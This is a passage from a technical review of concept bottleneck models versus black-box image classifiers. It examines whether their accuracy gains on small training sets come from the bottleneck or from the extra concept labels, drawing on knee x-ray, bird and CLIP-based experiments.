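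The black box fits 512 weights to n examples. When n is smaller than 512, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest total size. This solution recovers only the part of the target that lies along directions present in the examples. On average, n random examples cover a share n/512 of the target, so the risk is 1 − n/512.

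The concept model fits only 50 weights. The unnamed part of the target is unrelated to the concepts, so it acts like noise with variance e. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact risk for any choice of features. With k concepts and n ≥ k + 2 examples, the risk is e(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). For k = 50, e = 0.2 and n = 100, this is 0.2 × 99/49, or about 0.40, half the black box's risk of 0.80.

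The table adds two variants, one in which the concepts miss nothing and one in which they miss half of the target.

| Training examples | Black box | Concepts, nothing missing | Concepts, 20% missing | Concepts, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.31 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
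| 500 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

When none of the target is missing from the concepts, the concept model needs only 50 examples to learn it exactly. When 20% is missing, the concept model is ahead of the black box at 100 and 200 examples, but the black box overtakes it at 395 and reaches zero risk at 512. The concept model hardly improves after 395 examples because its risk can't fall below 0.2, however much data it has. When half of the target is missing, the concept model is behind at every training set size.

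In the row for 60 examples, the training set is barely large enough to determine 50 weights, so the unnamed part of the target causes large errors in the fitted weights. With 20% missing, the concept model therefore does worse than the black box from 35 to 65 examples. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected risk is infinite when the number of weights is within one of the number of examples. They also cite work in which a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes this peak. A penalty would help the concept model at 60 examples, but it would not lower the floor of 0.2.

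The concept model's early lead depends on people knowing which attributes matter. Fifty coordinates picked at random would account for only about 10% of the target on average, and the risk at 100 examples would be 1.82, much worse than always predicting the average. Belkin and colleagues prove that when the target is strong enough relative to the noise, using every feature beats using any random selection of fewer than n features, where n is the number of training examples. With "prescient" selection, in which the modeller knows beforehand which features matter most, the best number of features is at most n.

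The example favors the concept model because its concepts are free of error, whereas a real encoder has to learn them. It also puts the black box at a disadvantage, because the features of a real pretrained network are far from independent, and a few directions usually carry most of the variation. If the label depends on those directions, a black box needs far fewer than 512 examples.

### How many concepts to use

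*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, NeurIPS 2024) studies the same trade-off for a common kind of bottleneck model. These models use CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in one feature space, and treat each concept as a direction in that space. An image's score for "pointed ears" measures how closely the image's features align with that phrase's direction. The black box is a linear model on all the CLIP features.

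Their first theorem compares the risks of the two models. When the concepts capture everything in the target, the concept model has the lower risk, and using fewer concepts increases its advantage. When the concepts miss part of the target, the concept model's risk includes a penalty that matters more as the training set grows. A designer should therefore look for the smallest set of concepts that still captures the target, and can add marginal concepts as the training set grows. A redundant concept increases the risk because the model has one more weight to estimate.

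The theorem's exact formula is unreliable because its proof inverts a product of matrices using a shortcut that fails in general. With complete concepts and enough examples to fit them, least squares would make no error, but the formula still gives a positive risk. The worked example above shows the same qualitative pattern without relying on the formula.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also build the pattern into their definition of a concept. An attribute counts as a useful addition to a set only if a model using the enlarged set beats one using the smaller set when there is enough training data, and beats the black box when there is little enough. Concepts therefore raise accuracy on small training sets by definition. It remains an open question whether the attributes that people name meet this definition.

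The paper calls this the concept bottleneck assumption and gives two reasons for it. The first is that the tasks matter to people, who are often good at them, so the categories people use are likely to be informative. The second is that an attribute that helps one kind of learner is likely to help others. Both reasons are plausible for telling cats from dogs. They are weaker for tasks people do poorly, and the paper acknowledges that some relevant features may be ones nobody has expertise in.

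The paper's method uses a language model to propose candidate concepts. It discards those whose scores hardly vary across images and keeps each remaining one only if it lowers the error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The choice of concepts therefore depends less on human foresight and more on data. But this selection needs labelled examples, which weakens the case that concepts help when training sets are small. Even so, in the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, short concept lists had the predicted advantage when examples were few.

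Errors in concept scores also reduce accuracy. If a score equals the true value plus random error, least squares shrinks its weight towards zero. For example, when the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, the fitted weight is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the correct one. The weights of other, accurately measured concepts then shift to compensate. It may therefore be worth leaving an important concept out of a small set if the encoder detects it badly.

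### Leaving out what should not count

More training examples do not protect a model from a spurious correlation. Such correlations often come from a confounder, a factor that influences both the input and the label. If most dogs in a set of photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, the setting is a confounder, and a model that fits the data well will give weight to grass and sofas.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's second theorem treats confounders as directions in the feature space. It shows that the error a confounder introduces into a concept's weight is proportional to the overlap between their directions, and is zero when the two are perpendicular. "Pointed ears" should overlap little with "indoors", while "lying on a sofa" would overlap a great deal. The setting should therefore distort the weights less when the concepts are all body parts than when they include furniture.

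Under the information argument, each omitted feature was a possible loss, but here the omission is the source of the gain. People know that a dog on a sofa is still a dog, and the training data do not show this. Rudin mentions a network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. The word describes the x-ray machine and not the patient, so no radiologist would list it as a clinical finding.

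This protection requires two conditions. First, the concept directions must be perpendicular to the confounders in the network's feature space. Choosing phrases that don't mention the confounders does not guarantee this, because CLIP may have learned to associate "collar" with houses and streets. Second, the directions must be fixed beforehand, as the theorem assumes. An encoder that learns "pointed ears" from photographs in which only indoor animals have pointed ears may come to use the sofa as evidence for the ears, so that the confounder still affects the prediction. Koh and colleagues likewise do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and say that it depends on the concepts and on what changes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their prediction on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, and the results favoured concepts.

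### Splitting a task into parts

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, make a related argument about self-driving cars. An end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera and radar signals into steering and speed. Semantic abstraction, as they call it, divides the system into parts with clear meanings, such as one that detects vehicles and one that decides how to respond to them. They acknowledge that end-to-end training avoids the need to label the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that reason in steps and finds that learning from final answers alone can take more examples as the number of steps grows.

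Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider systems that must almost never fail. To tell a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that fails twice, a tester has to see some failures, which takes on the order of a billion examples. Testing an end-to-end system requires this many. In a divided system, an accident may require several things to go wrong at once. For instance, the camera and the radar must both miss a vehicle, and the vehicle must be in a dangerous position. Testers can measure how often each happens separately, which takes far fewer examples.

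Suppose an accident requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and each at most 1.1 times as likely when the others have occurred. The probability of all three is then at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their bound, about 23 million examples with none of the three events would establish this limit with 99% confidence. Testing an end-to-end system to the same standard would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

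Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming that the events are close to independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend this assumption for position and detection, since a car directly ahead is closer and easier to detect than one at the side of the road. But heavy rain could blind the camera and weaken the radar at the same moment. Ruling this out from data would take a very large dataset, because two of the events would coincide only about once in 10¹² examples. The assumption has to come from what engineers know about roads and sensors, just as the choice of concepts has to come from what people know about birds.

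Their bound for the whole system also includes the probability that it fails even though every part has worked, which they take to be close to zero. The counterpart in a bottleneck model is the probability of a wrong label despite correct concepts. Missing concepts cause this kind of error. Its probability seems to be small for the knee x-rays, since the true findings nearly determine the grade, but it is not small for the birds, judging by the image-level labels that Saralajew and colleagues examined.

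The argument also assumes that one mistake does little damage. If a label predictor can still name the right species when one attribute is wrong, several mistakes must occur together before it fails, and their probabilities multiply as they do for the car. But if a predictor needs every concept to be right, errors add up quickly. With ten concepts, each correct 97% of the time and independent of the others, all ten would be right only 74% of the time.

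## The case that the gains come from the extra labels

The comparisons so far unfairly favour the bottleneck model. On the knee x-rays, the black box learns only from the arthritis grade, while the bottleneck model also learns from the radiologists' ten findings. When the bottleneck model wins, the extra labels may explain the gain, and restricting the model to predict the grade from those findings may have had no effect or even reduced accuracy.

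A fair baseline would be trained on the same concept labels but could still use anything in the input. Comparing it with the black box would measure the effect of the labels, and comparing it with the bottleneck model would measure the effect of predicting only from the concepts.

### The multitask baseline

Koh and colleagues trained such a model, a multitask version of the black box with an added penalty that pushes the activations of its last layer to predict the concepts. They tried several weights for this penalty. Lower values are better in both error columns.

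| Model | Learns from concept labels | Must predict through concepts | OAI: error in grades (RMSE) | CUB: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | no | no | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |
| Multitask | yes | no | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 |
| Joint bottleneck | yes | yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |

In the knee experiment, the concept labels lowered the black box's error by 0.016, and the bottleneck restriction lowered it by a further 0.007. The labels therefore account for about 70% of the joint bottleneck's lead over the black box. The remaining 0.007 is smaller than the spread between multitask runs, so the restriction may have had no effect. The independent bottleneck, with an error of 0.435, did worse than the multitask model.

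On the birds, the extra labels cut the error by 1.3 points, which made the multitask model the most accurate in the comparison. The restriction then raised the error by 3.7 points.

It is a little surprising that the labels helped on the birds, because the 112 concept labels follow from the species and so add nothing about an individual photograph. They do show which species resemble each other and in what respects. A network that has to predict "black wing" for crows and ravens can learn the feature from both sets of photographs, which probably matters with only about 30 training photographs per species.

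Koh and colleagues left the multitask model out of their other experiments because correcting a concept cannot change its answer. Their curves for smaller training sets and their table of errors on changed backgrounds therefore compare bottleneck models only with black boxes. A bottleneck model that beat the black box in those tests might still have lost to a multitask model trained on the same labels without a bottleneck.

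### Hybrid models on small datasets

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) gave up interpretability as a goal and asked how much concept labels can improve accuracy when images are scarce. The later published version, *Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl, 2026), states this aim in its subtitle. Their models predict the concepts but also have a skip connection that carries the network's hidden activations to the output. One version adds these activations to the signal from the concepts, and another concatenates the two. A third version predicts the concepts one after another at successive layers, then passes all of them to the output together with the last hidden layer.

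They compared these hybrids with a plain bottleneck model and with a black box of similar design. On CUB, they built every model on the same frozen image network and trained it on six training set sizes, up to the full dataset. They retuned the learning rate and other settings for each model at each size, so no model used settings chosen for more data. The first two hybrids had about 240,000 and 252,000 trainable weights on CUB, against 249,000 for the black box, so size did not give them an advantage.

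CUB's concept labels are unreliable, so Opsahl and Antun also built ConceptShapes, a family of artificial datasets. Each image shows two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, at random positions and angles. The label is the pair of shapes, which gives 10, 15 or 21 classes depending on how many shapes are used. The concepts are five yes-or-no properties of the shapes, such as size, stripes and outline colour, and optionally four properties of the background. Each class has its own list of typical concepts. An image contains each typical concept with probability s and each other concept with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 the concepts are unrelated to the class, and at s = 1 the class determines them. The main experiments used nine concepts, s = 0.98, and between 50 and 250 images per class for training and validation combined. The researchers trained these networks from scratch and averaged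 the results over ten runs.

The hybrids were generally the most accurate models on both datasets, ahead of the plain bottleneck and the black box, and their lead was clearest when there were few images. Using five concepts instead of nine gave the hybrids less information about the class, and their lead over the black box narrowed a little. When the concepts were useless (s = 0.5), the hybrids did no worse than the black box, because the extra path let them ignore the concepts. These results suggest that the size of the gain depends on how much the labels reveal about the class, as it should if the labels cause the gain.

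The bird results fit that explanation less well. On about half of the test photographs, every model that predicted concepts got 15 or more of the 112 wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. The hybrids' advantage on CUB can hardly have come from correctly predicting concepts such as wing colour. Training on the concept labels may still have improved the hidden layers, but the experiment had no multitask model to test this.

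Opsahl and Antun also rounded every predicted concept to yes or no. The plain bottleneck model lost a good deal of accuracy, while the hybrids hardly changed. The plain model had therefore relied on the fine gradations in its scores, a sign of leakage. In another test, they altered photographs imperceptibly to change a plain bottleneck model's species prediction while leaving all 112 yes-or-no concept predictions unchanged. This worked on 57.4% of the test photographs that the model had originally classified correctly. Graded scores can thus carry information beyond the concepts themselves, as a hybrid's extra channel does, so a plain bottleneck's wins over black boxes are weak evidence that restricting a model to concepts helps.

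### What labelled steps add in theory

Research on language models has produced a theory of why such labels help. These models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train them on examples that include the reasoning. A concept label is a similar intermediate step between input and answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, calculate how many examples a learner needs when it sees the steps as well as the answers. They count only wrong answers, not wrong steps, as errors at test time.

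Examples let a learner eliminate wrong rules. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, one of them true, and the learner wants to be 95% sure of choosing a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. A worse rule can still agree with a random example almost 99% of the time, so the learner needs about 986 examples, the smallest n for which 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Now suppose the examples also label the intermediate steps, and each of the worse rules differs from the true rule in a step or in the answer on at least 20% of inputs. The learner then needs only 45 examples, because 0.8ⁿ shrinks much faster than 0.99ⁿ.

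Altabaa and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For a target error ε, they take every rule that is wrong on more than ε of inputs and find the one that labelled steps are worst at exposing:

I(ε) = the smallest value, over all such rules, of −log P(the rule matches the true rule in both steps and answer)

The number of examples needed grows like d/ε without labelled steps and like d/I(ε) with them, where d measures how large the class of rules is. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, labelling the steps never raises this bound for a finite class of rules, and it lowers the bound a great deal if every rule with bad answers also has visibly bad steps. In simulations with two simple kinds of rule, the number of examples needed closely matched the theory.

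*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* analyzes how the number of examples a learner needs changes as the chain gets longer. If the learner sees only answers, that number can grow at almost any rate, up to linearly with the number of steps. If it sees every step, the number does not depend on the length. This result assumes that all the steps come from repeatedly applying one fixed rule from a class of limited flexibility. A bottleneck model has only two steps, and they use different rules, so the result on length has little bearing on it.

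Altabaa and colleagues assume for their main result that some rule in the class gets every step and every answer right, though they also treat the case where no rule does. The knee findings come fairly close to meeting this assumption, but the bird labels do not, because they are assigned to whole species and do not always match what the workers saw.

The theory supports the labels view in one important respect, because it doesn't require the answer to be computed from the steps. But it does require some link between them. If any set of steps could go with any answer, there would always be a rule with perfect steps and bad answers. I(ε) would then be about ε, and the labels would not reduce the number of examples needed. In a bottleneck model, a wrong answer can come only from wrong concepts or a wrong label predictor, and there are relatively few label predictors to rule out. In a multitask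 model, the link is the layers that the two predictions share.

Koh and colleagues' linear model shows how much can depend on that link. Suppose the label predictor may use the d input coordinates as well as the k concepts, and least squares fits all the weights. At test time, the model uses its predicted concepts, which are themselves weighted sums of the coordinates, so the whole prediction reduces to a single weighted sum of the coordinates. Its weights are exactly those that the black box finds by fitting the label directly. This is an algebraic identity, which statisticians know as the omitted-variable formula, and it holds for any data. A linear multitask model without shared layers is also no better than the black box, because it fits the label separately. In this setting, the concept labels help only if the label predictor is restricted to the concepts, and that restriction helps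 only if the labels are used, since a narrow linear layer trained without them can still reproduce any weighted sum. The multitask model's success on real images must come from the layers it shares between concepts and label, which this linear model lacks.

Both theories account for the number of examples but not their cost. Labelling a photograph with 112 attributes takes far more work than labelling it with a species name, and a black box might do better if the same money bought more photographs. Koh and colleagues point out that adding concept labels can be the better choice in medicine, where a new x-ray or biopsy can be expensive or invasive for the patient, while a doctor already looking at an image may need little extra time to record the findings.

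### Letting other information through

If most of the gain comes from the labels, the natural design keeps the concepts and adds a side channel, such as extra units that aren't tied to any concept. A concept embedding model instead represents each concept with a vector rather than a single score, with one version for "present" and another for "absent". The vector can carry much more information than the concept itself, and a person corrects a concept by swapping one version for the other.

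*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds 20 free units and models how they vary together with the concept scores. When a person corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the free units that usually vary with it. The researchers tested several designs on CUB and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They used each dataset once with its full list of concepts and once with a much shorter list. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

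| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck with linked concepts | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual model | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With all 112 bird concepts, every model that learned from concept labels beat the black box, and the extra path added only half a point over the better of the two strict bottlenecks. With 22 concepts, the strict models scored 16 to 17 points below the black box, while the residual model still beat it. The black box's score differs between the two CUB columns even though it uses no concepts, so the two set-ups must also differ in some other way. On the animals, the concept labels did not raise accuracy in either case.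 The black box was already more than 92% accurate, so there was little room for improvement.

### Whether leakage is acceptable

Models with a side channel leak by design, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that it does, because a person who reads a score for "striped chest" should be able to trust that it reflects only that. The paper measures leakage by leaving some attributes out of the concept set and checking how well a separate network can recover them from a model's internal scores, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On MPI3D, a dataset of object images, a plain bottleneck model's scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about the omitted attribute, compared with 35% for the black box and 43% for concept embeddings.

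To reduce leakage, the paper adds a penalty that makes each score predictable from the true value of its concept. At full strength, the penalty eliminated the measured leakage on MPI3D, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The concepts in that dataset contain little information about the label, so nearly all of the plain model's accuracy had come from leaked information. On the bird dataset, the strongest penalty removed only part of the leakage and lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The paper argues that people should not regret such a fall, because it means predictions depend less on information outside the concepts.

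Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of loss, arguing that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. On CUB with 22 concepts, an independent bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with the same concepts and 500 free units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra part of the model holds whatever the input reveals about the label that the concepts omit, and the information belonging to each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong answers when every concept has its true value.

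Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models use concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor were also among the five largest in the independent bottleneck's. The average was 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point, and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the additional loss. This suggests that a hybrid trained with that loss uses concepts much as a strict model does.

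However, the comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 small ones can together still decide the answer. The accuracy figures suggest that they often do. The hybrid must be right on at least a quarter of the test photographs that the strict model gets wrong, yet its concept predictions are no better, so for many of those birds the displayed concepts cannot be the full reason for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a strict model with missing concepts cannot fully explain the label either, so a partial explanation with higher accuracy is preferable.

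A stronger reply from defenders of the bottleneck is that its purpose was to let people correct the model. Correcting a multitask model's concepts has no effect on its label, and a side channel can make corrections nearly useless. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged their side channel from 20 units to 500 and trained without an additional loss, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy. With that loss, corrections worked about equally well at both sizes. So corrections can still work with a side channel, but the model needs special training.

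Even that training may not be enough. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can come as close as one likes to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still make arbitrarily large errors after a correct intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga, also a co-author of this paper, had already conceded that the conditions alone do not guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues then trained hybrids on the birds with the additional loss and corrected 50 concepts one at a time in random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model's loss was at some point higher than before any correction. These rises were small, and also penalizing them during training reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%, with almost no change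 in accuracy.

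## Small training sets

Some people expect a bottleneck model to beat a black box on small training sets because good concepts help, and expect the black box to overtake it as data accumulate, as in the worked example with 50 concepts. Others attribute the early lead to the extra labels, so they expect it from any model trained on concept labels, with or without a bottleneck. Only experiments that include a multitask model, which is trained on concept labels but has no bottleneck, can distinguish these predictions, and most experiments on small training sets leave it out.

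### A quarter of the x-rays

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the knee x-rays and bird photographs. A sequential bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the x-rays had about the same error as the black box trained on all of them. On the bird photographs, the black box and the joint bottleneck model were more accurate than the other two bottleneck models at every training set size. The joint model was only slightly more accurate than the black box when there were few photographs.

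On the full training set, the sequential model had 5% less error than the black box, a gap of 0.023 of a grade. If it matched that black box with a quarter of the x-rays, then removing the other three-quarters raised its error by only about 0.023. Error on this task falls slowly as the training set grows, so a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in the number of x-rays. Needing a quarter of the data sounds far better than having 5% less error, but both figures describe the same gap.

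The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a multitask model, whose error on the full data was 0.016 below the black box's. If its error also rose by 0.023 for each fourfold cut in data, it would have matched the black box's full-data error with about 40% of the x-rays. On that untested estimate, most of the saving in x-rays would come from the concept labels.

The bottleneck also used more labels. It was trained on 5,335 x-rays, a quarter of the 21,340 in the training set, and each one needed labels for ten findings as well as a grade. That makes about 58,700 labels, against 21,340 for the black box. With 21,340 labels, the bottleneck could have been trained on only 1,940 x-rays, or 9% of the training set, and its error would almost certainly have been higher than the black box's.

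The number of labels is an imperfect measure of radiologists' work, because some labels took more effort than others. Two radiologists read each grade and both measures of joint space narrowing, while one read each of the other eight findings. The Osteoarthritis Initiative had radiologists record those eight findings only for participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for the many others. An x-ray therefore took between six and 14 readings, not counting any third opinions.

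| Model | X-rays | Labels | Radiologists' readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, all the data | 21,340 | 21,340 | 42,680 |
| Sequential bottleneck, a quarter of the data | 5,335 | 58,685 | 32,010 to 74,690 |

The bottleneck model's training data would have taken less reading than the black box's only if more than three-quarters of the bottleneck's x-rays came from people whose x-rays nobody had read for the eight findings. A clinic that can get few x-rays may still prefer the bottleneck, but one with a large archive of graded x-rays has little reason to have the findings read as well.

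Every x-ray with entered zeros has a grade of 0 on the merged scale, which counts grades 0 and 1 as 0. For these x-rays, eight of the ten concept labels follow from the grades and contain nothing that a radiologist saw in the bone. The labels still give the bottleneck some information that the black box lacks, because zeros were entered only when neither of the person's knees reached grade 2 at any of the five visits. Part of the bottleneck's advantage may therefore come from this extra information about the grades. The zeros probably also help explain why the true findings predict the grade so closely.

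For each subset, Koh and colleagues chose a new stopping point but kept the other settings, such as the learning rate, that had worked best on the full data. This adds to the uncertainty, because small training sets often need different settings and it is unclear which model was disadvantaged more. Opsahl and Antun avoided this problem by retuning every model at every size.

The training set also has only 2,456 people for its 21,340 x-rays, or almost nine x-rays per person. If Koh and colleagues sampled x-rays at random rather than people, a quarter of the x-rays would still include about nine in ten of the people. Models trained on a quarter as many patients would have much less variety to learn from, and the curves do not show how either model would do in that case.

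The bird subsets may have held more information than their size suggests. Koh and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the majority vote on the concept labels for each subset. If they did not, a model trained on five crow photographs had concept labels based on all the crows in the collection. Even if it had this help, the joint model gained little, perhaps because the labels only restate the species.

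The ten knee findings were selected from 18 that radiologists scored. The other eight, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, were each absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The models could not learn such rare findings accurately, and including them made the grade predictions worse. A quarter of the data would contain fewer positive examples of each finding, so the best list of concepts for a small training set may be shorter than ten.

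### How the best number of concepts changes with the data

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested this idea on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as dog, frog and ship. GPT-4 proposed 20 phrases for each class, such as "floppy ears" for dogs, and CLIP scored how well each phrase fitted each photograph. A linear model then predicted the class from the scores. The researchers used between 40 and 10,000 training photographs and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

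Small concept sets did best when there were few training photographs, and larger sets did best when there were many. The plot's caption gives the boundaries as fewer than 100 and more than 200. These may be numbers of photographs, with small sets doing best below about 100 and large sets above about 200. The caption appears to mean the number of concepts, but it uses the symbol n, which elsewhere in the paper stands for the number of training examples. The appendix also lists sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, and the pool of 200 phrases could not supply a set larger than 200. On either reading, the direction matches the theory.

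The experiment does not reproduce a real shortage of data, because the researchers selected the phrases using the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 labelled photographs. They added one phrase per class at a time, picking the one that gave the lowest error when they trained a model on half of that set and tested it on the other half. A concept model then trained on only 40 photographs still benefited from phrases selected using thousands.

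The black box in this comparison, a linear model on CLIP's image features, may also have been weaker than necessary. Both models used exact least squares, apparently without a penalty on large weights. The features have 512 coordinates, so with noisy labels the error would peak between two of the training sizes, 320 and 640, much as it peaked at 60 examples in the worked example. A penalty would probably have helped the black box most at the sizes where a concept model with 50 weights was already past its own peak.

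On the CUB birds, photographs of 101 kinds of food and photographs of 47 kinds of texture, the concept model also beat a linear classifier on the same CLIP features when there were fewer than ten photographs per class. The linear classifier overtook it as photographs became more plentiful. The worked example produces the same crossover, but these results come from real images. Ten photographs per class means 470 texture photographs but 2,000 bird photographs, so the concept model could keep its lead up to a larger total on tasks with many classes.

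In another test on CIFAR-10, they compared their concept sets with those of an earlier method, the label-free concept bottleneck model. Both methods used the same prompts, CLIP features and type of classifier, and differed only in how they selected phrases. Their own sets gave higher accuracy at every training size, by 7.3 to 17.7 points, so the choice of concepts evidently matters a great deal. But if the selection again drew on the large labelled training set, part of that gap comes from those labels, and a developer with few examples could not expect the full gain.

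### Few-shot tests with vision-language models

In a few-shot test, a model learns from a small number of labelled images per class, typically one to 16. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues ran such tests on LaBo, a concept bottleneck model, in *Language in a Bottle* (2023). In LaBo, GPT-3 writes phrases about each class, an algorithm keeps those that are distinctive and overlap little, and CLIP scores each image against them. Yang and colleagues reported that LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than a linear classifier on the same CLIP features when each class had one labelled image. With more images, the two were about equally accurate.

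LaBo's lead turns into a small deficit when data are plentiful. Gong and colleagues compared it with a linear classifier on the full training sets of 11 datasets. LaBo averaged 85.72% and the linear classifier 87.38%, and LaBo was behind on ten of the 11. A model with a useful but incomplete set of concepts should show this pattern of a lead on small training sets and a small deficit on full ones.

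Gong and colleagues also tested their own model, PCBM-ReD, with one, two, four, eight and 16 images per class. Over the 11 datasets, it was 5.01 points more accurate than LaBo on average. These averaged results don't compare PCBM-ReD with a linear classifier, but LaBo beats one at one image per class, which suggests that PCBM-ReD does too. At 16 images per class, either PCBM-ReD or the linear classifier could be more accurate.

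However, these models have information about the classes before training. PCBM-ReD sets the initial weights of its label predictor using CLIP's representation of the sentence "This is a photo of" followed by the class name. Before training on any labelled images, it averages 69.73% accuracy, almost the same as CLIP's 69.69%. LaBo similarly starts with a link between each phrase and the class that GPT-3 wrote it for. An ordinary linear classifier has no such information and must learn to recognize a puffin from a single photograph.

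A fairer comparison would use a black box that also starts from CLIP's representations of the class names. The nearly identical accuracies without labelled images suggest that this black box would start at about the same accuracy as PCBM-ReD, and the few-shot results don't show that the concepts would then help PCBM-ReD learn faster. PCBM-ReD's advantage at one image per class could come from information about the classes already in the language model and CLIP, with the bottleneck only one way of using it.

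Gong and colleagues' final selection step uses no class labels, which they present as an advantage for few-shot use. But it still uses training images, as do the earlier steps that extract and name the concepts. If these steps used the whole training set in the few-shot tests too, the model was built using thousands of unlabelled photographs that were not available to a linear classifier trained on one photograph per class.

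In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025) call their model data-efficient because it needs fewer images for concept discovery. They use pretrained networks to cut out regions of training images, such as a beak or a wheel. They then group similar regions, treat the centre of each group as a concept and name it after the English word closest to it in CLIP's feature space. On ImageNet, concept discovery uses 50 images per class, 96% fewer than other methods that learn concepts from data. On the birds, which have few photographs per species, they use all the available images.

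This saving does not mean that the label predictor needs fewer labelled examples. The model has 2,048 concepts by default, while the CLIP networks that Prasse and colleagues use have between 512 and 1,024 features. The label predictor therefore has more weights to fit than a linear classifier on the features, although a penalty pushes many of them to zero. The argument that a short list of concepts leaves less to estimate does not apply here.

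### Random words as a control

If a model is more accurate because its phrases describe the classes, replacing the phrases with nonsense should remove the advantage. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling Around for Performance*, using CLIP without any labelled images. Earlier work had improved CLIP's accuracy by averaging over descriptions written by a language model, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters and got comparable gains on many classification tasks. The gains probably came from averaging over many varied sentences that all still contained the class name.

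Their finding does not transfer directly to bottleneck models. The phrases in a bottleneck are usually shared between classes and do not have to contain a class name, so random phrases cannot benefit from the name in the same way. But a linear bottleneck can have the same problem for a different reason. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* used random strings to show that, with enough phrases, the scores preserve nearly everything in the image features.

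That approach doesn't work with few concepts. Fifty random phrases cover only a small part of the feature space, so they would probably do badly, as the 50 random coordinates did in the worked example. Gong and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect on three datasets of real images. Their selected concepts gave higher accuracy than a random sample from the same pool, most noticeably when the bottleneck was small. With their selection, accuracy almost stopped rising at 300 concepts. Concepts from a standard list of common English words also did worse than those they had drawn from the images.

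Those comparisons suggest that the choice of concepts matters most when the list is short, which is where a bottleneck should help most. They do not show that the concepts' meaning matters, since a random sample from the pool also consists of meaningful phrases, and they do not cover the few-shot setting. A proper control would be a bottleneck of random words with the same number of concepts, the same initialization from class names and the same labelled images.

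In 2026, Skirzyński and colleagues ran a related check on drawings of two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as foot shape. They trained label-free bottleneck models, which were 72.7% accurate with concepts written by a language model and 74.2% accurate with single words ranked by CLIP, so the language model's descriptions were no better. A black box reached 88%.

They then tested whether the label predictors relied on the concepts themselves. For a selection of robots, they replaced some concept scores with high or low values that matched the model's own yes-or-no answers. This kept every answer the same but removed the fine gradations in the scores. Accuracy on these robots fell by 7.8 points with the language model's concepts and by 5.2 points with the single words. A bottleneck model trained on correct concept labels lost no accuracy in the same test. The label-free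 models were therefore using leakage, which could also explain a few-shot advantage from the same kind of scores.

### Tasks that split into parts

With limited data, bottleneck models have had their strongest results on tasks where the answer depends on several smaller questions. Each question may be easy to learn, but the rule that combines them is hard to find from the final answers alone.

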